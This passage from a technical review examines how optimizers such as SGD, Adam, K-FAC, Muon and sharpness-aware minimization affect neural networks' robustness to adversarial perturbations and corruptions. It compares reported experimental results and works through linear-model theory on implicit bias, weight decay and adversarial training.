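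Their theory is about GD, and they did not compare SGD with an adaptive method. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they compared Adam with Adam plus K-FAC, and on CIFAR-10 they trained only with Adam. They treat Adam as a first-order method that learns slowly in the same way as GD, although Adam's rescaling already counteracts some of that slowness.

Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on unperturbed MNIST and FashionMNIST images, ten times each, for up to 1,000 epochs. Training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks kept rising long after that, and faster with K-FAC. At ε = 0.3, Adam with K-FAC reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. They compare the MNIST result with a published figure of 3.5% for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, the Adam network reached about 60% at ε = 8/255 after 4,000 epochs, more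 than the 47% they quote for an adversarially trained network.

These figures need confirmation with a stronger attack. The PGD attack used steps of 2/255 from a single starting point, with just enough steps to add up to ε. At ε = 8/255 that is four steps, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all four move it in the same direction. The networks in Ma and colleagues' study, which were trained for 200 epochs, had less than 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

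The long training may also have weakened the attack. As a network scales up its outputs to lower the loss, its gradients on correctly classified images become tiny, and rounding can distort or erase the signal that PGD follows. Accuracy under PGD would then rise even if the decision boundary stayed in place. The results are also suspicious because Haldar and colleagues found gains at every attack size, whereas in the two-feature example, better protection against small attacks weakens protection against large ones.

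Networks with batch normalization showed no gain from longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias. They cite a proof that, in certain linear models, batch normalization favors equal margins for all training points, while ordinary networks favor the largest possible minimum margin. An ineffective attack could also explain the difference, since batch normalization restricts the range of activations and may limit the growth of the outputs. Testing the saved networks with a gradient-free attack would help decide between these explanations.

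Haldar and colleagues also use their theory to explain why adversarial training works. Perturbing the training images in all directions increases the variance along low-variance directions, so GD learns them faster.

### How preconditioning changes the order of learning

Second-order and adaptive methods both multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) compares them on one scale by setting P = Sᵖ, where S is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In a linear model with squared error, the learning speed along a principal component with variance λ is then proportional to λ^(1+p).

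GD has p = 0 and full second-order methods have p = −1. Adam corresponds only roughly to p = −½, because it divides by the square root of the squared gradients but rescales individual weights, not principal components. For the two correlated pixels, the sum and difference directions have variances of 1.99 and 0.01, so GD learns the sum 199 times as fast as the difference. The ratio falls to 14 at p = −½ and to 1 at p = −1.

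Learning all directions at the same speed can make a model worse. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) studies whitening, which rescales the data so that all principal components have the same variance. In many datasets, the high-variance components carry the signal and the low-variance ones carry mostly noise. GD then learns the signal first, and stopping early leaves most of the noise unlearned. After whitening, GD learns both at once. In linear models, second-order steps on the original data have the same effect as GD on whitened data.

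Wadia and colleagues also proved that whitening can even make generalization impossible for networks with a fully connected first layer and rotationally symmetric random starting weights. Such a network can use the inputs only through their dot products, which measure how similar two examples are. If there are at least as many features as examples, whitening the training and test data together sets all dot products between different examples to zero. The dot products then no longer show which training examples a test example resembles, so the network's predictions contain no information about the test labels. The effect should be minimal when examples far outnumber features. Experiments also showed that regularized second-order methods, which only partly equalize the directions, can train faster and sometimes generalize better.

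Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, calculated the final test error of linear regression with more features than examples. They compared GD with natural gradient descent, which in this model uses the inverse of the true input covariance (p = −1). The error has two parts:

- The variance, caused by noise in the training labels, is smallest for natural gradient descent.
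- The bias, the error that remains without label noise, is smallest when P matches how the true weights are distributed over the input directions. GD is best if the true weights are about equally large in all directions, and natural gradient descent does better if they are concentrated where the inputs vary least.

Natural gradient descent's advantage under label noise seems to contradict Wadia and colleagues, but they consider models whose training is stopped early, while Amari and colleagues consider the end of training. Amari and colleagues also find that GD can have lower error with early stopping, even where natural gradient descent has the lower final error. The advantage also depends on knowing the true covariance. If the covariance is estimated only from the training examples, natural gradient descent reaches the same final solution as GD. Amari and colleagues' analysis does not cover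 most adaptive methods, because these change the span of the gradient.

In this model, natural gradient descent can predict better than GD on clean data and still be more sensitive to ℓ2 perturbations. Among all exact fits to the training data, GD starting from zero finds the one with the smallest ‖w‖₂, while natural gradient descent finds the one with the smallest outputs on typical inputs. Large weights in low-variance directions hardly affect those outputs, so the natural gradient solution can contain them, but they increase the response to a perturbation. In Haldar and colleagues' setting, however, second-order steps lead to the same solution as GD, only faster.

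### Useful and misleading low-variance cues

Yoshida and Nitanda tested how the preconditioner affects trained networks. They added faint Gaussian noise to each MNIST training image. The noise was specific to the digit's class, so both the digit and the noise predicted the label. They treated the digit as the high-variance cue and the noise as the low-variance one. At test time, they broke the link between one of the cues and the label. The table gives a two-layer network's accuracy in percent.

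| Optimizer | Both cues valid | Only the digit valid | Only the noise valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 99.5 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Adam | 99.9–100 | 49.7 | 68.6 |
| K-FAC | 100 | 21.6 | 88.7 |

Adam relied more on the faint cue than GD did, at nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. This supports part of Ma and colleagues' explanation by manipulating the input directly, which their own frequency experiments did not do. But the cue was informative during training, so the result concerns learning from small signals, not weight in directions that carry no signal. It is also a reason not to expect robustness from K-FAC in general, because when a low-variance cue duplicates a stronger one, K-FAC favors the low-variance cue, which is easier to disturb.

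The difference between Adam and SGD was smaller in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where Yoshida and Nitanda replaced the images' lowest-variance principal components with class-specific noise. When only the remaining image content indicated the correct class, accuracy was 81.9% with SGD, 74.9% with Adam and 18.6% with K-FAC. When only the noise indicated the correct class, accuracy was 9.9%, 12.8% and 76.1% respectively, so SGD and Adam were both close to chance. The K-FAC results varied by about 15 points between runs.

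Their theory covers a single ReLU neuron whose target depends equally on all principal components once each is scaled to the same variance. Every value of p leads to the same final loss, but a lower p makes the neuron more sensitive to low-variance components. If the starting weights are very small, however, nearly all the neuron's sensitivity is to the highest-variance component for any p above −1. This result implies that GD and an idealized Adam would eventually have the same preference.

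### Muon's update

Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of numbers, while Muon treats them as a matrix. It first averages past gradients into a matrix M. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly M connects each pair. Muon sets all non-zero singular values to one, which gives the update

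Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η UVᵀ

In practice, a few matrix multiplications (Newton–Schulz iterations) approximate UVᵀ without computing the decomposition.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has this gradient:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| Output 2 | 4.95 | 5.05 |

The gradient matrix has singular values 10, for the sum of the inputs, and 0.1, for their difference, so GD's step is 100 times as strong along the sum as along the difference. SignGD replaces all four entries with 1, which gives a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, so its step ignores the difference. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which is equally strong along both. Unlike Adam's rescaling, Muon's does not depend on the coordinate system.

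In a first layer, as in the linear model, Muon's update stays in the span of the data, so it strengthens weak directions but adds no weight in directions where the data do not vary. However, it does not distinguish weak signal from weak noise, so it can still put weight on uninformative low-variance directions.

### Corrupted images and text

Ruan and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the severity levels and three training runs.

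| Network and optimizer | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 23.2 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 19.8 | 24.1 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| ResNet-18, Muon | 24.5 | 27.1 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 32.2 |
| ViT-S, SGD | 47.8 | 39.1 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| ViT-S, Adam | 54.5 | 42.4 | 61.2 | 58.5 | 54.1 |
| ViT-S, Muon | 55.9 | 44.0 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 55.8 |

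SGD beats Adam by 3.4 points in the convolutional network, which agrees with the result Ma and colleagues got on a much larger dataset, but Adam beats SGD by 4.9 points in the vision transformer. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between runs, so SGD's advantage does not carry over to every architecture.

Neither comparison holds clean accuracy equal. Ruan and colleagues matched the training budget and chose the settings with the best validation accuracy. SGD often trains transformers less well, so its ViT-S may just be a worse classifier. The ResNet-18 results are ambiguous for a similar reason. If high-frequency sensitivity caused Adam's deficit, the deficit should be much larger for noise than for blur, which removes high frequencies. In percentage points, the gap is about the same for all four groups of corruptions, as we would expect from a general difference in accuracy. As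 a percentage of Adam's accuracy, SGD's lead is largest for noise (17%) and smaller for blur (13%), which gives the frequency explanation some support.

Weight decay may also have contributed. "Adam" here means AdamW, and SGD also used decoupled decay. Both used a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ on the ResNet-18. Under AdamW's rule, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to this coefficient times the learning rate. SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than Adam, so its weights probably shrank faster, including any that the training loss did not constrain.

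Muon beats the better of the other two optimizers by 0.3 points on the ResNet-18, about the size of the variation between runs, and by 1.7 points on the ViT-S. All these figures measure average performance under common corruptions, not resistance to worst-case attacks.

Ruan and colleagues also tested language models on web text with added typing errors, such as inserted, missing, swapped and mistyped characters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next token. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters scored 37.9 when trained with Muon and 39.7 with Adam. One with 354 million parameters scored 31.9 with Muon and 33.6 with Adam. As with the images, a model that predicts ordinary text better would also tend to score better on corrupted text.

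Measurements inside the networks don't consistently explain the rankings. Ruan and colleagues trained a linear readout for each layer of the ViT-S and found the largest margins with Muon in most layers. They also computed the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a layer's activations use. Averaged over layers, it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. Yet Adam's ViT-S was more accurate than SGD's on corrupted images, so a higher effective rank doesn't guarantee more robustness.

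### The theorem on margins

Ruan and colleagues prove a theorem about a linear classifier for classes that come in groups, such as breeds within the group "dog". Each input has a component of strength a shared by its whole group and a component of strength b unique to its class, with a ≤ b. Training can separate the groups, the classes within each group, or both. Let ρ be the strength of the separation between groups divided by the strength of the separation between classes within a group. At equal training loss, a larger ρ means a smaller average margin, because classes within a group remain close together.

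With n classes per group, ρ stays constant during training for Muon and for signGD, which stands in for Adam:

- Muon: ρ = √(1 + na²/b²)
- signGD: ρ = 1 + na/b

For n = 100 and a = b/2, these are 5.1 and 51. Muon therefore has the larger margin at every loss level when there are many groups and many classes per group. It also has a larger margin than GD until the loss becomes extremely small.

The equations in the theorem's proof can be used to rank GD against Adam, although the theorem itself does not do so. GD's ratio starts at 1 + na²/b², which is 26 in the example, and then stays below that value. It is therefore always below signGD's, so GD has the larger margin at equal loss. This agrees with the results for ResNet-18 but not for ViT-S. As with the measured margins, a larger margin here does not guarantee a more robust classifier.

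### When equal learning backfires

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes learning all components at the same speed as having both benefits and drawbacks. It reviews a theory of two-layer linear networks in which each component has a strength s, a singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs. GD learns the components one after another, each in a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first, in a time proportional to √s. If one component is 100 times weaker than another, GD takes 100 times as long to learn it, while simplified Muon takes a tenth as long.

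To test this in a convolutional network, Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to MNIST images, at a position that revealed the digit's class, and measured accuracy on images without the pixel. The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting for much longer than the one trained with Muon and reached a higher peak accuracy. At the end of training, when the handwriting and pixel indicated different classes, the SGD network mostly followed the handwriting, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel.

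Which optimizer did better depended on how bright the misleading pixel was. When it was faint, SGD did better because it learned the stronger cue, the handwriting, first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger cue, because it learned the handwriting at the same time as the pixel.

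## Which changes to training reduce the difference?

Adversarial training has the strongest support as a way to reduce the difference. In linear regression with ℓ2 perturbations, it gives nearly every optimizer the same target. In deep networks, it raises robustness whichever optimizer is used. It can also narrow the differences between optimizers, but in some settings it widens them. The linear model also supports using weight decay and adding noise to the training inputs, although ordinary amounts of weight decay should help Adam much less than SGD.

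### Smaller starting weights

Ma and colleagues suggest starting all weights at zero as a simple fix for GD in the linear model. This makes GD more robust, but signGD still adds unused weight when it starts from zero, so a difference between the two remains.

In a deep network, starting all weights at zero would block learning, because the gradient of each hidden layer is multiplied by the weights of the layers after it. Common initialization schemes already keep the starting weights small, so making them smaller would help little.

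### Weight decay

An ℓ2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖₂² to the loss, which gives every weight a gradient towards zero. In the linear model, the weight on component i at the minimum is

w̃ᵢ = w̃ᵢ* · σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

If the variance σᵢ² is zero, the weight is zero for any positive λ. Useful weights also shrink, especially where the variance is low. Ma and colleagues warn about this bias. With λ = 0.0001, the three-pixel model's brightness, slope and bend weights become 4.95, 9.62 and 0, compared with targets of 5, 10 and 0.

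The penalized loss has only one minimum, so GD and signGD approach the same solution if signGD's learning rate shrinks towards zero. But signGD removes unused weight far faster than GD, as it does when the bend has a small variance.

AdamW lacks this advantage because its decoupled decay bypasses the rescaling, and the shrinkage per step, ηλ, is small at Adam's usual learning rates. For example, Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule uses learning rates of 0.2 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam. Over 200 epochs of this schedule, assuming batches of 128 images, a common SGD decay of λ = 0.0005 would remove 98% of a weight that receives no gradient, while AdamW with PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01 would remove 8%. AdamW would need λ = 0.5 to match SGD.

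Weight decay at these settings could therefore widen the gap. Ma and colleagues did not test this in their main experiments, which used no weight decay for any optimizer. Tang and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues used AdamW in their ImageNet comparisons, and SGD still mostly produced the more robust convolutional networks. Decoupled decay at ordinary strengths thus does not reliably remove the difference, but neither comparison varied the decay to see whether a larger value would.

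### Noise and low-pass filtering

In the linear model, adding random noise to the training inputs has the same effect as an ℓ2 penalty. If the noise is independent of the data and has variance τ² in every pixel, it raises the expected loss by (τ²/2)‖w‖₂². Every input direction then has a variance of at least τ², so every weight affects the expected loss. Noise with τ² = 0.0001 gives the same weights as the penalty above: 4.95, 9.62 and 0.

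Adding noise only in unneeded directions avoids the bias. Noise along the bend alone penalizes only the bend weight, so the minimum is at exactly 5, 10 and 0. For photographs, this would mean adding high-frequency noise during training. It would work less well if those frequencies carry information about the label, because the noise would then penalize the network's use of that information.

In the linear model, low-pass filtering the training inputs helps only if the test inputs are filtered too. If only the training inputs are filtered, training cannot correct any weight on the removed frequencies, and disturbances at those frequencies still reach the model at test time. In the three-pixel example, removing the bend from every input makes the signGD solution behave exactly like the GD solution.

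The available measurements provide little evidence about the gap between optimizers, because Ma and colleagues did not train with added noise and reported only clean accuracy for networks trained on filtered images.

### Adversarial training in linear regression

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a perturbed version that raises the loss. In a network, an attack algorithm has to search for this version, but linear regression allows the same exact formula as the adversarial risk above. With rᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ as the error on example i, Khoury's objective over n examples is

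½ Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₂)² = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ² + ε‖w‖₂ Σᵢ |rᵢ| + (nε²/2)‖w‖₂²

The last term is an ℓ2 penalty. The middle term makes errors more costly when the weights are large.

Unused weight increases ‖w‖₂ without changing any error rᵢ, so it always raises this objective. Khoury concludes that every minimum lies in the span of the data. The objective is also convex, and it has a single minimum for every ε except possibly ε = 1/‖ŵ‖₂, where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that fits all the labels exactly.

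A short calculation explains the exception. With labels of ±1 and t between 0 and 1, the weights tŵ have an error of size 1 − t on every example, and the attack adds εt‖ŵ‖₂. If ε = 1/‖ŵ‖₂, and only then, the total is 1 for every t, so the loss is constant from zero weights to the exact fit.

Khoury infers that any reasonable optimizer finds the same solution, but the formal result requires an optimizer guaranteed to minimize any strictly convex function, even one with kinks. This objective has a kink wherever an error rᵢ is zero. Convergence proofs for sign-based methods usually assume a smooth loss, so the result does not automatically apply to signGD or Adam.

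In the 2017 counterexample, adversarial training would lead an adaptive optimizer to the solution that SGD finds without adversarial training, instead of the usual fragile one, if the optimizer reached the minimum. Khoury proves that this solution minimizes the adversarial objective for ε up to 1 if the classes are balanced. If one class is three times as large as the other, the guarantee holds only up to ε = 0.5. Neither SGD nor adversarial training finds the model that uses only the label feature, which is even more robust.

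The three-pixel model shows how the outcome depends on ε. Minimizing its adversarial risk gives:

| Training ε | Brightness and slope weights | Bend weight |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.043 | 5 and 10, as on clean data | 0 |
| 0.043 to 0.099 | smaller than on clean data | 0 |
| above 0.099 | both 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training with a small ε removes the unused weight without the bias of an ordinary ℓ2 penalty. Near the exact fit, the middle term of the objective grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square, so even a slight error raises the objective more than smaller weights would lower it. With a large ε, the attack can cancel the input, which typically has a length of about 0.11, and the best model ignores the input.

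*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) makes the connection to weight decay precise for SGD. For Gaussian inputs with many dimensions, the adversarial risk evolves as if SGD were solving ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that change during training, up to constant factors. If training converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression (least squares with a fixed ℓ2 penalty). Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the adversarial minimum, even without label noise. The analysis does not cover adaptive methods.

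For ℓ∞ perturbations, Khoury does not expect the minimum to be unique or to lie in the span of the data. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same ‖w‖₁ and therefore the same ℓ∞ risk, so the optimizer still determines which one training reaches. In the three-pixel model, the zero-loss solution with the smallest ‖w‖₁ has a bend weight of about 3.5, which sets the middle pixel's weight to zero. Some weight in a zero-variance direction can therefore make a model more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to ℓ2 attacks.

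### Khoury's adversarially trained networks

Khoury also trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with each of the five optimizers. Training used PGD attacks with limits of 0.3 (ℓ∞) and 1.5 (ℓ2) on MNIST, and 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.117 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10. The table gives the normalized area under the robustness curve, the same measure used earlier for ordinary training.

| Optimizer | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
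|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Adam | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| RMSprop | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Adagrad | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Every network is more robust than its ordinarily trained counterpart. On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst optimizers shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05 for ℓ∞ attacks and from 0.08 to 0.05 for ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it stays at 0.04 for both attacks, although the areas are several times larger.

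The differences can be large at a particular attack size. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SGD kept 91.5% accuracy and Adagrad 83.5%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SGD with momentum kept 45% and RMSprop 34%.

The ranking is also more consistent than under ordinary training. SGD, with or without momentum, is best or tied for best in all four columns, and Adagrad is last or tied for last. But each result comes from a single network, and Khoury ran a smaller search over learning rates because adversarial training takes so much compute. The gap of 0.01 between SGD and Adam on MNIST's ℓ2 test could easily be due to chance.

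### Why the optimizer can matter more in classification

Tsilivis and colleagues found that adversarial training can make the optimizer's implicit bias more important. They studied linear classification with the exponential loss, which under attack becomes

Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖\_\*)

where ‖w‖\_\* is the dual norm for the type of perturbation. If a classifier gets every training point right even under the worst attack, doubling its weights lowers this loss. Many directions of w can therefore bring the loss to zero. In Khoury's regression problem, by contrast, large weights always add to the loss, which leaves a single finite minimum.

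Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent with infinitesimal steps approaches the smallest weights, measured in the optimizer's own norm, that classify every perturbed training point with a margin of at least 1. Equivalently, training minimizes a sum of the optimizer's norm and the attack's dual norm, with more weight on the dual norm as the perturbation size ε grows.

Take the earlier training set of two points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, and train under ℓ∞ attacks. Applying the theorem to GD and signGD gives these directions and ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary:

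| Training ε | GD's direction | GD's distance | signGD's direction | signGD's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 | (1, 1) | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 | (1, 1) | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | (11, 1) | 1.92 | (1, 1) | 1.50 |
| between 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | (1, 0) | 2.00 |

A moderate ε improves GD's classifier and leaves signGD's unchanged, so the gap widens. Once ε exceeds 1, relying on the second input does more harm than good, and both methods stop using it. More generally, Tsilivis and colleagues show that the choice of norm stops mattering at the largest ε for which a linear model can still separate the perturbed classes.

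The example concerns distances on the training set, but the same pattern appeared on new data. In simulations with synthetic inputs, Tsilivis and colleagues compared GD with coordinate descent, which tends to find solutions with a small ‖w‖₁ and is therefore suited to resisting ℓ∞ attacks. When most inputs were non-zero and all of them mattered for the label, the two methods generalized about equally well in the absence of attacks. Under adversarial training with few examples, their generalization gaps (training minus test accuracy) differed by more than 20 points.

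They then compared GD with signGD in neural networks. In the first test, they trained a network with one hidden layer on subsets of MNIST containing only the digits 2 and 7. Without adversarial training, the two optimizers generalized similarly. With ℓ∞ adversarial training at ε = 0.2, both reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but signGD's accuracy on attacked test images was 4.11 points higher, averaged over three runs. SignGD also avoided robust overfitting, the late decline in robust test accuracy that occurred with GD.

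In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, GD did better instead. Its lead was larger with fewer training images and a larger ε. Adversarial training therefore does not consistently favor one kind of optimizer, and a linear analysis cannot predict which will do better in a given network. The effect of sample size may help explain why Khoury, who used nearly the full MNIST training set, found only small differences.

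### AdamW, Muon and SGD in larger networks

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, published in May 2026, compares SGD, AdamW and Muon on networks with up to 303 million parameters. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets. The networks were trained against attacks of the same type and size, and the figures are for the most robust checkpoint of each run.

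| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 (78.6) | 39.6 (65.2) | 43.9 (78.0) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1 (80.0) | 42.5 (69.9) | 46.7 (83.2) |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1 (76.0) | 42.6 (73.4) | 46.6 (82.1) |
| ViT-B | 31.0 (64.7) | 12.1 (17.9) | 30.4 (60.7) |
| ViT-L | 34.3 (70.2) | 12.9 (17.0) | 31.8 (60.4) |

Muon beats AdamW on all five networks. It beats SGD on the two wide convolutional networks but not on the smaller one or the transformers. The study also trained each network against ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 attacks, and a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. If an image counts as correct only when the network classifies it correctly under all three attack types, Muon beats AdamW in 19 of 20 combinations of network and training attack, and beats SGD in 12.

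AdamW does worse mostly because its models did not train well. On the transformers, its clean accuracy is below 20%, where chance is 10%. On the three convolutional networks, AdamW keeps 58–61% of its clean accuracy under attack, while SGD keeps 54–58%. These results therefore do not show that AdamW is more fragile at equal clean accuracy.

The study's settings may partly explain its results. It lists a starting learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks and 0.001 for transformers, with a separate value only for AdamW on ViT-L. A rate of 1.0 would be far too high for AdamW, so it is unclear how training was tuned for the convolutional networks.

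The ranking also depends on when training stops. On WideResNet-34-10, SGD's accuracy under attack fell from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 37.2% after 100 epochs, while AdamW's fell from 42.5% to 41.4%. AdamW would therefore appear more robust if only the final networks were compared.

SGD did best on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks reached 22.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW, measured on 2,000 images. Clean accuracy was 56.0%, 48.4% and 42.4%, respectively. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* attributes Muon's result to its sensitivity to the learning rate and other settings at this scale, and calls for more tuning before drawing a conclusion.

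The study's theory offers little explanation for Muon's successes. It proves that under Muon with weight decay λ, no weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of more than 1/λ or the matrix's starting maximum, whichever is larger. With the λ of 0.0005 used on CIFAR-10, that limit is 2,000 per layer, which is too high to ensure robustness.

### Different optimizers for clean and attacked images

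*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison. Its method trains three copies of a network, one on clean images, one on ℓ∞ attacks and one on ℓ2 attacks. It averages their weights into a single network and periodically resets the copies to that average. Each copy can have its own optimizer.

Wang and colleagues used SGD with momentum for all three copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as a baseline, then switched one copy at a time to Adam. Using Adam for the ℓ∞ copy noticeably lowered the averaged network's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and using it for the ℓ2 copy did the same for ℓ2 attacks. Using Adam for the clean-image copy gave the highest clean accuracy with comparable robustness.

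In this set-up, Adam did harm only when it was used to train on attacked images, not clean ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Adam's updates on clean images cause the problem. However, the two copies trained with SGD may have corrected any fragile weights from the copy trained with Adam. Adam was also run with only one starting learning rate, 0.0001, so a better setting might have reduced its disadvantage on attacked images.

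### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

In a linear model, SAM does not remove unused weight. Its temporary move and the gradient computed after that move both lie in the span of the data, so GD steps based on that gradient do not change unused weights. SignGD steps still move outside the span because they use only the gradient's signs. Ma and colleagues cite a proof by Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) that SAM can lead to robust models in linear classification. With GD-type steps, such a benefit must come from balancing weight differently among directions in which the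 data vary.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* combined SAM with adversarial training. On WideResNet-34-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, SAM's best checkpoint reached 46.1% robust accuracy, about the same as Muon's and 2 points above SGD's. Its final network reached 46.2%, 9 points above SGD's, so SAM largely avoided robust overfitting. On ViT-B, SAM's best checkpoint was 3 points below SGD's, but its final network was 2 points above. These comparisons treat SAM as a separate optimizer, so they cannot show whether it brings Adam closer to SGD.

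SAM computes two gradients for every weight update, but this matters less in adversarial training, where generating each attack already takes about ten gradients. In one of the WideResNet-34-10 runs, training took 12% longer with SAM than with Muon.
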